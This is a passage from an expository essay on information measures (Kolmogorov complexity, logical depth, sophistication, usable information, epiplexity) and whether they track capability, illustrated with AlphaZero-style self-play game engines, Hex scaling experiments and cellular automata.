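In a second version, the cream particles moved independently and could share a cell. The blurred picture again seemed to become complex, mostly as an artefact of cells flickering between two shades at the border. The apparent rise in complexity flattened out when Aaronson and colleagues used seven shades and smoothed the borders. They also proved that this version never becomes complex. After t steps on a grid of side n, the smoothed picture very probably has a description of about log n + log t bits plus a constant.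 For a grid of side 100 after a million steps, that is 27 bits plus the constant.

The rise and fall remained after the correction in the version with swaps, but the evidence for it is only numerical. The size of a compressed file gives an upper bound on complexity, and showing that the tendrils are really complex would require a lower bound.

Random motion keeps adding information to a physical cup, so the cup isn't closed in the sense used for self-improving programs. A simulation can be closed if it takes its random choices from an ordinary pseudo-random generator. The code, the generator's starting number and t then determine every picture, so the pictures' Kolmogorov complexity stays low throughout. Gzip can't find that short description, so the size of its output reflects both tendrils and noise. The experiment therefore measures structure as it appears to an observer with limited computation.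 Epiplexity, proposed by Finzi and colleagues, measures this more systematically. The fall in measured structure also shows that more running time can destroy structure as well as create it.

### Whether any of these measures tracks capability

Logical depth captures something about capability that length misses. A table recording whether each program shorter than 30 bits halts has about 2^30 entries and would fill 134 megabytes. The first 30 binary digits of the halting probability Ω hold the same information in four bytes, so the table and the digits each have a Kolmogorov complexity of about 30 bits, give or take a constant. But a program with the table needs only one look-up to determine whether a given program halts, whereas a program with the digits must first do an enormous amount of computation. Ω is random and therefore shallow, as *Computational Depth* notes, while the table becomes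 extremely deep as the permitted program length grows.

But depth is neither necessary nor sufficient for ability. The one-line program for addition is shallow and gets every answer right. A directory of random telephone numbers is also shallow, and no amount of computation can replace it. Short answers can't be deep, even if they are very hard to find. For example, perfect play from chess's opening position leads to a win, a loss or a draw, and a tiny program can print any one of these immediately.

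Conversely, the 1,000-bit strings missing from the list of quick outputs are deep but have no evident use. Some deep files are designed only to take up disk space. They are used in proofs of space, procedures by which a computer shows that it has set aside a certain amount of storage. If the stored file could be compressed and then quickly restored, a cheat could keep only the compressed version. According to *A Complexity-Theoretic Approach to Proofs of Space* (2026), any such procedure therefore yields a way to find strings that can be compressed well only if decompression is allowed to be slow. A short description that decompresses quickly may still exist, provided it is hard to find.

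Aaronson and colleagues also object that short, fast programs can produce very complicated behaviour. The Game of Life, a simple set of rules for cells on a grid, quickly generates patterns that many people would call complex. A measure based on running time gives these patterns a low score.

Nobody can compute these measures, either. For K, a better compressor at least gives a better upper bound. Estimating sophistication requires searching at once for the best model of x and the best way to specify x within that model. Estimates of logical depth can rise or fall as knowledge improves, because a newly found shorter program might disqualify a fast one that had seemed short enough. Finzi and colleagues point out that no one can prove a particular string's sophistication exceeds some constant. Such a proof would also show that the string's K is high, which Chaitin's theorem rules out. *Sophistication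 vs Logical Depth* also proves that slightly increasing the margin c lowers the sophistication of some n-bit strings by at least three quarters of n.

Depth is more informative about tasks than about programs. *Low-Depth Witnesses are Easy to Find* gives a way to find values that satisfy a logical formula if at least one solution has computational depth of order log n, even if that solution is long. Likewise, the depth of an answer table under a deadline gives the number of extra bits a fast player needs compared with the shortest slow one. For perfect chess, that number is probably enormous. Neural networks trained from the rules alone show that strong but imperfect play needs far fewer extra bits.

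*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) comes closer to a measure of capability by separating two machines that Bennett's definition treats as one. A fixed reference machine measures the length of descriptions, while the system under study does the computing. The depth of a task for that system is the least work it needs to succeed, given an input at most slightly longer than the shortest description of a successful response. Because the reference machine stays the same, the work needed before and after a change to the system can be compared. A closed program that spends a year filling in a table of answers may have the same Kolmogorov complexity at the end as at the start, but it then needs much less work to answer each question.

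## Experiments with game players trained from the rules alone

AlphaZero does a long computation once so that each later answer takes little work. The program, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, learns chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. It starts from random play, with the rules but no human games, and within hours or days beats the best earlier programs. It works much like the closed program imagined in connection with Levin search. That program generates problems, solves them by search, and trains a guesser on the solutions.

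### The training loop

AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a tree search. For any position, the network gives a probability p for each move and a value v, which estimates the result from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). The search uses these numbers to look ahead, and it usually finds better moves than the network's first choice. Training then brings the network's outputs closer to what the search found. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2018) describes a cycle that can be summarized in six steps.

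1. Give the network random weights.
2. Start a game. Before each move, run 800 simulations. Each simulation follows a line of play until it reaches a position the search hasn't evaluated, runs the network there, and uses v to update the average value of every move on the way.
3. Pick a move at random, in proportion to how many simulations tried it. Store the position with these proportions, called π.
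4. When the game ends, apply the rules to get the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1, and attach it to every stored position.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty for large weights. The first term measures how badly the network predicted the result, and the second how far its move probabilities were from the search's.
6. Play the next games with the adjusted network.

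Like MC-AIXI-CTW, AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search. At each position on the way down, a simulation takes the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the move's average value so far, P is the network's probability for it, n is the number of simulations that have tried it, and N is the number that have passed through the position. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, sets c to 1.5. Suppose that after 100 simulations, move A has P = 0.6, n = 80 and Q = 0.10, while move B has P = 0.1, n = 4 and Q = 0.05. A scores 0.21 and B scores 0.35, so the next simulation tries B. If B keeps doing well and ends up with 600 of the 800 simulations, its target probability is 75%, and training raises the network's 10% towards that.

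The network's early value estimates are worthless, so at first the only reliable information comes from finished games. Once the network can evaluate positions just before the end, the search can use those evaluations to assess earlier positions. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes self-play as a natural curriculum, with examples that run from easy to hard.

### What goes in and what comes out

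*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) lists everything AlphaZero was told about each game. It had the exact rules, which it used to simulate moves and score finished games. Its inputs and outputs matched the layout of the board, so a chess position became 119 grids of 8 × 8 numbers. It also had a maximum game length and the typical number of legal moves, which set the amount of random exploration.

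A compact program containing all this, written from scratch, might break down roughly as follows.

| Ingredient | Estimated length |
|---|---|
| Rules of chess | 5 kilobytes |
| Encoding of positions and moves | 2 kilobytes |
| Network design, search and training loop | 20 kilobytes |
| Numerical routines that a software library normally supplies | 50 kilobytes |
| Settings, such as the learning rate | under 1 kilobyte |
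| Random seed | 32 bytes |

These generous guesses add up to less than 100 kilobytes, or 800,000 bits. DeepMind's actual software was no doubt much longer, because it had to run quickly on thousands of chips.

The seed is enough because a pseudo-random generator can produce all the random numbers from it. The original run wasn't strictly closed, since timing differences between chips could affect the order of the updates. But Silver and colleagues got similar performance from every independent run, so AlphaZero's skill doesn't depend on a lucky seed or lucky timing.

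The computation was enormous by comparison. For each game, 5,000 of Google's first-generation neural-network chips generated self-play data and 16 newer chips trained the network. Training took 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, or about 2.9 billion positions, counting repeats. The chess run produced 44 million self-play games. *Search-contempt* (2025) estimates that training such an engine probably cost tens of millions of dollars.

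| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 13 days |
| Opponent | Stockfish, 2016 computer champion | Elmo, 2017 computer champion | AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's previous program |
| Result | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses | 91.2% of games won | 61% of games won |

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) gives the size of AlphaZero's network as 20 blocks with 256 channels each. Each block contains two layers of 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 weights, for a total of about 24 million. At 32 bits each, the weights fill about 95 megabytes, nearly a thousand times the estimated length of the program that produced them. Finzi and colleagues treat this as a puzzle, because the classical measures of information imply that AlphaZero learned almost nothing. The amount of information in its weights depends on the measure used.

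The length ceiling is a poor guide to capability here, whether length means file size or Kolmogorov complexity. The file has 24 million weights both before and after training. The training step number adds at most 20 bits to the description, as in any chain of successors, so the same bound of about 800,000 bits on Kolmogorov complexity covers both a network that has barely started training and the one that beat Stockfish.

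The program was long enough for the best play all along, as a sceptic could point out here and with MC-AIXI-CTW. But a limit that is above every level of play, from random moves to beating the world's best program, is of very little use for predicting how far a program can improve.

### Training against search

AlphaZero plays well partly because of what training has stored in its network and partly because it searches before each move. Braun's experiment separates the two. Braun trained a chess network with 6.32 million parameters, starting from random weights. Training took two and a half days on eight graphics processors (GPUs) and used 3.25 million games. The trained network then played Stockfish 13 with different amounts of search. The ratings are on the Elo scale, where a player rated 400 points above its opponent should score about 91%.

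| Searches per move | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 1,658 |
| 100 | 2,456 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 |

Every row uses the same network file. The number of searches takes at most 17 bits to write down, and raising it from zero to 100,000 adds almost 1,600 points. Braun estimates that even the longest search takes under five seconds. The returns diminish, with the first hundred searches adding about 800 points and the last tenfold increase adding fewer than 140.

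Search helps little without training. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks to play Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. Every network searched 64 positions per move, but the untrained ones played about as badly as random players.

On each board, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points until play was close to perfect. A player with twice the computation of its opponent won about two games in three. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago, where larger networks also played better.

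Jones also varied the size of the board, from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Each step up multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by about seven, so going from the smallest board to the largest multiplied it by about 118,000. The rules of Hex don't get longer, since only one digit in the program changes. But Jones allowed larger networks on larger boards, from 4 layers of 2 neurons up to 8 layers of 1,024. A harder version of the game took far more computation and a bigger file, while its shortest description stayed about the same.

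Training and search can replace each other. Jones found that each tenfold increase in training computation cut the search needed for the same strength by a factor of about 15. At that rate, a network that needs to search 512 positions per move could do without search after about 200 times as much training. Jones had expected a gain in strength to take much less computation during play than in training, and explains the result by noting that a search only has to deal with the position on the board, whereas training has to prepare for every position that might come up. But training is done only once, so its computation per move falls as the program plays more games.

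AlphaZero's match with Stockfish shows the same trade-off in chess. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish. AlphaZero still won when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and so examined about one ten-thousandth as many positions.

Better code can also save computation. Facebook's ELF OpenGo, a replication of AlphaZero for Go, took about 74 GPU-years to train. Wu's program KataGo became stronger than ELF after about 1.4 GPU-years. Wu measured how much individual techniques contributed by doing shorter training runs that each left one out.

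| Technique | Extra training time without it |
|---|---|
| Mixing quick searches with thorough ones | 37% |
| Forcing some exploration, then removing its traces from the training targets | 25% |
| Giving each part of the network information about the whole board | 60% |
| Also predicting the opponent's reply | 30% |
| Also predicting the score and who will own each point | 65% |
| Supplying Go-specific information, such as which stones are open to a standard capture | 55% |

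Together these factors come to about nine, which Wu suspects is an underestimate for a full run. This supports the sceptics, because a somewhat longer program did learn much faster. But ELF had come close to the same strength without the extra length, by using about fifty times the computation. Later KataGo networks trained for more than 15,000 GPU-days, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), compared with about 500 for the version that passed ELF.

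### Chess without search

A network can learn so much from search that it plays well without it. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero, trains its network to match the share of simulations that its search gives each move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) notes that the network chooses strong moves even without search. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), another Leela network, BT4, won all five games against a human rated above 2,100 while running only once per move.

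*Chessformer* (2026) trained a network with 191 million parameters to imitate Leela and choose moves without looking ahead. The network also improved the full Leela engine, which used it to win several top computer tournaments that included Stockfish. Stockfish still ranked first on an April 2026 rating list quoted in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), at 3,652 to Leela's 3,444.

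The strength of these players depends on their opponents. A 270-million-parameter network from Google DeepMind reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against humans, but *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) notes that it scored only 2,299 in a tournament of engines. Looking just one move ahead still helps. According to *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025), a value network that compares the positions after each legal move chooses better moves than a network that picks a move directly.

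More training doesn't always improve a network. When *Beyond Search-Imitation* trained a searchless network further by unrestricted self-play, the network got better at short checkmates, but its success rate on five-move checkmates fell to 7% of the original level. A version that explored according to the network's original move probabilities improved at every depth. The computation has to go into a training signal that preserves what the network already does well.

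Leela learned from self-play, and *Chessformer*'s network learned from Leela. A single closed program could run both stages of training and output a player that needs no search, so the bound on closed programs also applies to that player.

### Three programs for one game

Programs that play Hex on a 9 × 9 board can have similar shortest descriptions but differ in everything a user would notice. One such program, minimax, tries every move, every reply and so on to the end of the game, then chooses the move that most limits the best result the opponent can get. Another looks up the best move in a complete table. A third uses a trained network with a small search.

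| Program | Storage | Work before the first game | Work per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | a few kilobytes | none | up to 81!, or 6 × 10^120, sequences of moves |
| Table of perfect play | up to about 4 × 10^38 bits | up to about 5 × 10^37 entries to fill in | one look-up |
| Trained network | up to about 35 megabytes | about 3 hours on one GPU | 64 positions |

At 10^18 sequences per second, minimax could take 10^95 years to choose its first move. Skipping sequences that can't affect the choice greatly reduces the number, but might still leave about 10^61 even with the best possible order of moves. Filling in the table at 10^18 entries per second would take more than a trillion years, and nobody could store it. The network's size is calculated for the largest design that Jones tried, with every neuron in one layer connected to every neuron in the next.

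A short program can generate any of the three. The table is the output of minimax run on every position, and the network is the output of a training program. All three therefore have a Kolmogorov complexity of less than 100 kilobytes, and this measure does not show that only the network can play a game in a practical amount of time.

Unlike the table, the network isn't guaranteed to give a perfect answer in every position. In ordinary games, Jones's best players were competitive with MoHex, a specialised program that plays perfectly on boards of this size. They could still make mistakes in strange positions that good players never reach, where the table would be right. The network takes up so much less space partly because it doesn't have to be right in every position.

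Silver and colleagues explain that chess engines can look up the best move in tables of perfect play for endings with up to six, or sometimes seven, pieces. AlphaZero used no such tables.

### Chess ideas that nobody put in

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, also tested whether AlphaZero's network had learned ideas that human players use, such as whether a side has both its bishops or can capture the enemy queen. For each idea, they fitted a simple linear formula to predict the answer from the activity in one layer of the network. They used positions from human games, which AlphaZero never trained on.

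The formulas mostly failed in the untrained network. For many ideas, they kept failing until about 32,000 training steps, after which accuracy rose quickly. A chess position already determines whether a queen can be captured, so the network hadn't added that fact. McGrath and colleagues point out that a deterministic calculation can't create such information but can make it easier for a limited observer to extract.

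Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched AlphaZero for ideas that humans didn't already have. They compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with lines its search had rejected, and looked for a direction in which the network's activity was consistently stronger along the preferred line. They treated each such direction as a candidate concept, then collected other positions in which it separated the preferred line from the rejected ones.

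*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the study, describes the filters that removed most of the candidate concepts. To find out whether a concept was teachable, the researchers trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on examples of it and tested that version on new ones. Before training, this version chose the right move in fewer than 20% of the test positions. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct the concept better than patterns from human games could, which removed 27.1% of the rest and left about 17 of every thousand original candidates.

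In one example, most players would capture a pawn with a rook to press an attack on the black king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first rank, to regroup slowly on the other side of the board. The move takes pressure off the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only way to keep White's advantage.

Four leading grandmasters, including current and former world champions, tried to solve puzzles based on the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and tried new puzzles, and all four improved. Four people is a very small sample, and practice might account for some of the gain. Another limitation is that the score measured agreement with AlphaZero, though its moves are a good guide to strong play.

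AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so it must have derived these concepts from the rules alone, whether or not people already knew them. The rules imply every good plan in chess, just as the axioms of arithmetic imply their theorems, but nobody can find those plans just by reading the rules. Computation turned what was implicit in a few kilobytes of text into concepts that strong players could learn and use.

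### Objections

The rules of a game determine who won, without error and with very little computation. Few tasks outside games can be scored so easily and reliably, which limits how far one can generalise from AlphaZero. But the length ceiling still fails, because it is supposed to hold for every closed program. The example also fits the earlier result that length is no obstacle on a test that a short program can administer. Whether language models can find a scoring method good enough for training on problems they set themselves is a separate experimental question.

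DeepMind's researchers also put knowledge into the method, choosing the network, the search and the training rule after decades of work by others. An automated process had tuned the settings on AlphaGo Zero, and AlphaZero reused them for all three games with few exceptions. These choices are part of the 100 kilobytes, so they don't affect the argument about length. Performance also doesn't seem especially sensitive to them. When Silver and colleagues replaced the board-shaped encoding of chess and shogi moves with a plain list, training was slightly slower and the final result almost the same.

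But people took a long time to find those few kilobytes, and AlphaZero had no part in the search. AlphaZero improves its network, and the better network produces better training games, but the learning code never changes. It therefore improves itself only in a narrow sense, and it can't show that a program could invent a better AlphaZero.

Superhuman Go programs also had blind spots that much weaker opponents could exploit, and *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) found that three later repairs still left the programs beatable.

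Finally, games are closed worlds, and Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each one. The chess network is no use for Go. Even a small change to a game can make a network play much worse. The 270-million-parameter chess network, which *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) rates at 2,750 in ordinary chess, plays closer to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. In *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's own announcement, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) acknowledge that systems with one highly developed skill often fail at slightly modified tasks.

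Some of this narrowness comes from the training. KataGo's self-play varied the rules and board size, so one network learned to handle all the variations. In a few hundred kilobytes, a closed program could contain the rules of a hundred games or a generator that invents new games. But it could not learn from any amount of self-play which diseases are common in a particular district.

### Why the human genome is a weaker example

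The human genome might seem a more impressive example of a short text producing a much larger and very capable system. It has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, so it would fit into 750 megabytes. An adult brain has about 100 trillion connections, and storing even one bit for each would take more than 12 terabytes.

But a person also takes in information from outside the genome. By a common rough estimate, the eyes send the brain about 10 million bits per second, which adds up to some 500 terabytes over twenty years of waking life. Much of this is repetitive, but it includes books and conversation, through which children receive the results of other people's thinking. Even before birth, the genome needs a living cell to read it and a mother's body to supply the right conditions. Nobody can separate what the genome contributed to an adult's abilities from what came in later.

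AlphaZero received no outside chess knowledge after training started, so researchers don't have to separate what it was given from what it worked out itself. They can also repeat the experiment with a different seed, a larger board or a tenth of the computation, and see what changes.

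## Information as measured by learners with limited computation

AlphaZero's network learned to beat Stockfish, yet algorithmic information theory implies that training added almost no information to it, because a short program describes the whole training process. Shannon's information theory, which measures how unpredictable a random source is, leads to the same conclusion, because a deterministic calculation can't make its output less predictable than its input.

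Finzi and colleagues resolve this puzzle by dropping both theories' assumption that whoever receives the data has unlimited time to compute. With unlimited time, you could work out perfect play from the rules of chess, so a trained network would give you nothing new. But if you had only an hour, you would much rather have the network than the program that trains it.

### Randomness from a short seed

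A pseudorandom generator is the simplest example of a program that creates information for observers with limited time. It quickly stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer one. A common design encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key, and joins the results. From a 256-bit seed it can produce a gigabyte, or 8 billion bits. The generator's code and the seed completely describe that gigabyte, so its Kolmogorov complexity is probably no more than a few thousand bits. Its Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits, because there are only 2^256 possible outputs.

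An observer who doesn't know the seed could in principle find it by trying every possibility, but at 10^18 seeds per second this would take more than 10^51 years. A generator counts as secure if no fast test can distinguish its output from coin tosses. A test is fast if its running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. The probabilities that such a test accepts the generator's output and that it accepts real coin tosses may differ by at most ε(k), which must shrink faster than 1/k, 1/k² and every higher power of 1/k as the seed length k grows. No fast program can then predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing. To an observer limited to fast programs, the gigabyte is as unpredictable as 8 billion coin tosses, although a deterministic program made it from a 256-bit seed.

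Nobody has proved that secure generators exist, but they do if one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, and modern cryptography relies on the assumption that they exist.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put the observer's limits into the definition of information. They start with a family V of predictors that the observer is able to use. A predictor f sees some data x and assigns a probability f[x](y) to each possible answer y. The remaining uncertainty about the answer is

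H_V(Y|X) = the minimum, over all f in V, of the average of log 1/f[x](y),

and the usable information, or V-information, is the amount by which seeing X reduces the uncertainty:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

H_V(Y) is the uncertainty of the best predictor in V that isn't given X. If V contains every possible function, I_V is Shannon's measure of the information X gives about Y.

Processing can never increase Shannon's measure, but it can increase V-information, as decryption does. Suppose that an intercepted message shows whether an army will attack tomorrow, and that both answers are equally likely beforehand. The message was encrypted with RSA, and the public key is known. The encrypted text and the key together determine the original text, so by Shannon's measure both texts give the same information about the attack. Let V consist of programs that can read ordinary language but can't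 break codes. They can only guess from the encrypted text, so its V-information is zero. If the best of them is 90% sure of its answer after reading the original text, and is right 90% of the time, its uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. Decryption has therefore raised the V-information from 0 to 0.53 bits.

Someone with the private key can decrypt the message quickly, but the key might count as information from outside. A closed program that stores only the message and the public key can instead find the private key by factoring, given enough time. It then has more usable information, and all the increase comes from computation.

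The same thing happens inside neural networks, whose internal activity may determine an answer in such a tangled way that a simple predictor can't extract it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes such activity as high in total information but low in usable information. AlphaZero's network is an example. McGrath and colleagues could extract many chess ideas from it with simple formulas only after the network was trained.

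V-information has two drawbacks for studying self-improvement. According to Finzi and colleagues, it limits the time a predictor takes to answer but not the time needed to find the predictor. It also measures how well the best predictor does, rather than how much that predictor had to learn.

### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Epiplexity, the measure that Finzi and colleagues propose, is the length of the best model of some data that runs within a time limit. They treat the dataset X as the outcome of a random process and consider every program P that can do two things within T steps: calculate the probability it assigns to any given dataset, and generate datasets with those probabilities. P* is the program that minimises

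|P| + E[log 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E means the average over possible datasets. The first term is the cost of describing the model, and the second is the cost of describing the data with the model's help. The epiplexity S_T(X) is the length of P*, and the time-bounded entropy H_T(X) is the second term for P*.

For example, suppose that a crude model takes 1,000 bits and leaves 60,000 bits of data to describe, while a slower but better one takes 9,000 bits and leaves 40,000. If T allows both models, the slower one gives the smaller total, 49,000 bits rather than 61,000, so the data have an epiplexity of 9,000 bits and a time-bounded entropy of 40,000. If T allows only the crude model, the same data have an epiplexity of 1,000 bits and a time-bounded entropy of 60,000.

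A sequence of coin tosses has tiny epiplexity and high time-bounded entropy, since the best model simply gives every sequence the same probability. Both are tiny for a string of alternating zeros and ones.

Sophistication also counts only the structured part of a description, but it ignores running time. Adding a time limit to its definition doesn't work, because a small interpreter with a timer can then serve as the "rules" for every string, and everything else counts as arbitrary data. Epiplexity prevents this by requiring P to calculate probabilities. The interpreter would have to calculate the probability that a random input makes it print a given dataset, which it generally can't do within the time limit.

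T limits the best model's running time, not the time needed to find that model. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) therefore describes epiplexity as a static quantity that measures how much structure is available in principle, without counting the resources needed to learn it.

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) uses the word both for the time-limited measure and for the Shannon information that an agent's internal state contains about its surroundings. A closed program can't increase the second quantity by computation, for the same reason it can't work out random telephone numbers.

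### What the theorems prove

Finzi and colleagues prove that a secure generator G, which turns a k-bit random seed U_k into n bits, increases the time-bounded entropy by nearly n − k bits:

H(G(U_k)) − H(U_k) > n − k − nε(k) − c,

where c is a constant and the time limit can be any polynomial. For the gigabyte made from a 256-bit seed, n − k is only 256 bits short of 8 billion.

The proof turns any good compressor into a test for randomness. A model P saves t bits on an n-bit output if it assigns that output probability 2^−(n−t). Probabilities sum to at most 1, so P can save t bits or more on at most 2^(n−t) strings, and a truly random string is among them with probability at most 2^−t. For the generator's output, that probability can be higher by at most ε(k), because otherwise checking whether P saves t bits would be a fast way to distinguish the generator's output from random strings.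 Summing these probabilities over t from 1 to n gives an average saving of at most 1 + nε(k) bits.

All of this new information is random content, not structure. A second theorem shows that the output's epiplexity is at most c + nε(k), which is close to a constant. This follows from the first result because the model that treats all strings as equally likely needs only about n bits, and entropy accounts for nearly all of them. One appendix heading in the paper also mentions an increase in epiplexity, but the proof under it covers only entropy. A program could create any amount of time-bounded entropy by printing pseudorandom bits, without getting better at anything.

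The theorem on structure is much weaker. If one-way functions exist, some n-bit data sources have epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to log n, which is only about 40 for a trillion bits of data. The proof uses sources that scramble random inputs with a secret key. A model that stores the key predicts such a source very well, while any particular short program does well for only a negligible fraction of keys. If there are few enough short programs, they all predict poorly for some key. The cryptographic assumption allows the proof to rule out only a polynomial number of programs, so it covers only programs up to about log n bits long. The proof also doesn't identify the key.

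So no theorem shows that a short program can create megabytes of learnable structure. Finzi and colleagues think it likely, but haven't proved, that a source's epiplexity can exceed the length of the program that generates it by more than any constant, even for an observer with more time than the generator.

These results also assume that the observer doesn't know the seed. An observer with a closed program's code and seed, and enough time to run it, can reproduce its output exactly. For that observer, the output's epiplexity is at most the length of the code and seed, plus a constant. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) makes a similar point about simulated markets, where the epiplexity of the prices can fall sharply once the learner has the simulator's code.

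A closed program has its own code and seed, but it may not have time to repeat its calculations. AlphaZero's self-play, for example, used far more chips than training its network did. A learner with only the training chips couldn't regenerate the games in the same time, so to that learner the games could contain far more structure than the short program that produced them. Finzi and colleagues discuss AlphaZero as an example but don't measure it.

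Mathematics gives a similar example. The blog post *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* points out that a short program can, by trying all possible texts, list every theorem the proof checker Lean accepts. A predictor with limited time would probably do better with a longer program that stores the most reusable parts of mathematics.

### Estimating epiplexity from a training run

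Nobody can search through all programs that run within a time limit, so researchers consider only neural networks. They measure how much information training put into a network's weights, rather than counting the stored weights. There are two ways to do this.

Prequential coding uses the network's loss, which is the number of bits the network needs to encode each new piece of data just before it trains on that piece. The sum of these losses is enough to describe both the data and the final network. To estimate the network's share, Finzi and colleagues subtract the number of bits that the final network would need for the same data:

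|P| ≈ Σ (log 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log 1/P_M(Zᵢ)),

where Zᵢ is the data at step i, Pᵢ is the network at that step and P_M is the final network. On a graph of the loss, this is the area between the curve and its final level. If the loss averages 4.0 bits per token over a billion tokens (words or parts of words) and ends at 3.8, the estimate is 200 million bits, or 25 megabytes. With random data the loss never falls, and with trivial data it falls at once, so the area is small in both cases. It is large only if the network keeps improving for a long time.

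This estimate is heuristic. It subtracts one upper bound from another, so the result needn't be an upper bound on anything. The identity that justifies the subtraction can also fail for programs with a time limit. Nobody can take the estimated number of bits and reconstruct the network from them.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does yield a valid description. It uses a student network and a teacher network. The teacher usually has the same design as the student and trains on real data.

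1. The student generates a numbered list of candidate training batches, using a pseudorandom generator with a known seed.
2. The teacher accepts one candidate, by a rule that makes the accepted batches follow the teacher's own probabilities.
3. The encoder records the number of the accepted candidate.
4. The student trains on that batch, and the cycle repeats.

Anyone with the recorded numbers and the seed can regenerate the accepted batches and train an identical student, without the teacher or the real data. Each number takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits, where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits needed to encode the teacher's data with the student's probabilities. If the two networks agree, the student can use the first candidate, and the record takes almost no bits. The total length therefore reflects what the teacher had to add rather than the amount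 of data.

Finding an acceptable candidate takes about 2^KL attempts. If KL is 100 bits for one batch, that is about 10^30 attempts, so researchers calculate the record's length without producing the record. Finzi and colleagues find that prequential estimates are typically several times larger than requential ones. The two methods usually rank datasets similarly, although nothing guarantees this.

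### How much information trained weights contain

Qiu and colleagues used requential coding to measure networks trained on text and images. Networks with 100 million parameters, trained on 2 billion tokens, took less than 4 bits per parameter to describe, which is about the limit for methods that compress the weights directly with little loss of performance. Language models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using computation efficiently, took close to 1 bit per parameter. At that rate, a billion parameters take 125 megabytes, compared with 4 gigabytes for the uncompressed 32-bit file. Larger models also took fewer bits per parameter.

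A larger network can have a shorter description than a smaller one that performs equally well, even though its file is larger. Qiu and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to the same loss and found that the description shrank as the parameter count grew a hundredfold. A group of eight networks that averaged their predictions also reached a single network's loss with a shorter description, despite having eight times the parameters.

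All of these lengths are upper bounds, and part of the advantage comes from computation. Reconstructing a larger network from its description takes more computation, and Qiu and colleagues think extra computation might also shorten the descriptions of small networks.

Requential coding can only make a network's description longer during training, because it adds bits at every step and never removes any, even when the network forgets what it learned earlier. The sceptics could point out that the description got longer as the loss fell within a single training run, but it would have done so whatever happened to the loss. These networks also learned from outside data, whereas AlphaZero learned from self-play. The program that trains AlphaZero is already a shorter description of it than a record of millions of self-play games could be.

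The same method measures how much a network can learn from different kinds of data. Given 5 billion tokens of each, networks learned very little from random or repetitive strings, much more from images, and the most from text. Finzi and colleagues had found the same order for text and images, and over 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable detail.

They also derive a formula for larger datasets from the prequential estimate and published measurements of how loss falls with more training data. For a trillion tokens of text and unlimited computation, it gives an epiplexity of about 11 gigabytes and a time-bounded entropy of about 330 gigabytes. By this rough estimate, about 3% of the information in the text is structure that networks can learn.

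### Three rules of equal length

Cellular automata provide the most direct evidence that a short program can create learnable structure. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, a cell's new value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. A rule sets the new value for each of the eight possible combinations, so eight bits specify a rule and there are 256 rules.

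Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict how a row of 64 cells would look 48 steps later. They generated the starting rows by running each rule for 1,000 steps from a random row, to get past any unusual early behaviour. They used requential coding to estimate how much structure and how much randomness 100 million tokens of this data contained.

| Rule | Behaviour | Training loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
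|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | regular | quickly reaches its lowest level | low | low |
| 30 | chaotic | doesn't fall | as high as possible | almost none |
| 54 | patterns that move and collide | keeps falling with more computation | medium | high |

Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so after 48 steps the row has only moved 48 places. Rule 30 scrambles the row so thoroughly that the networks learned nothing. Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along the row and interact when they meet, and a network can learn to recognise them.

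All three rules are eight bits long, and the program ran each for the same number of steps, so neither program length nor running time explains the difference in what the networks could learn. A closed program could produce all of this data if it took its starting rows from a pseudorandom generator.

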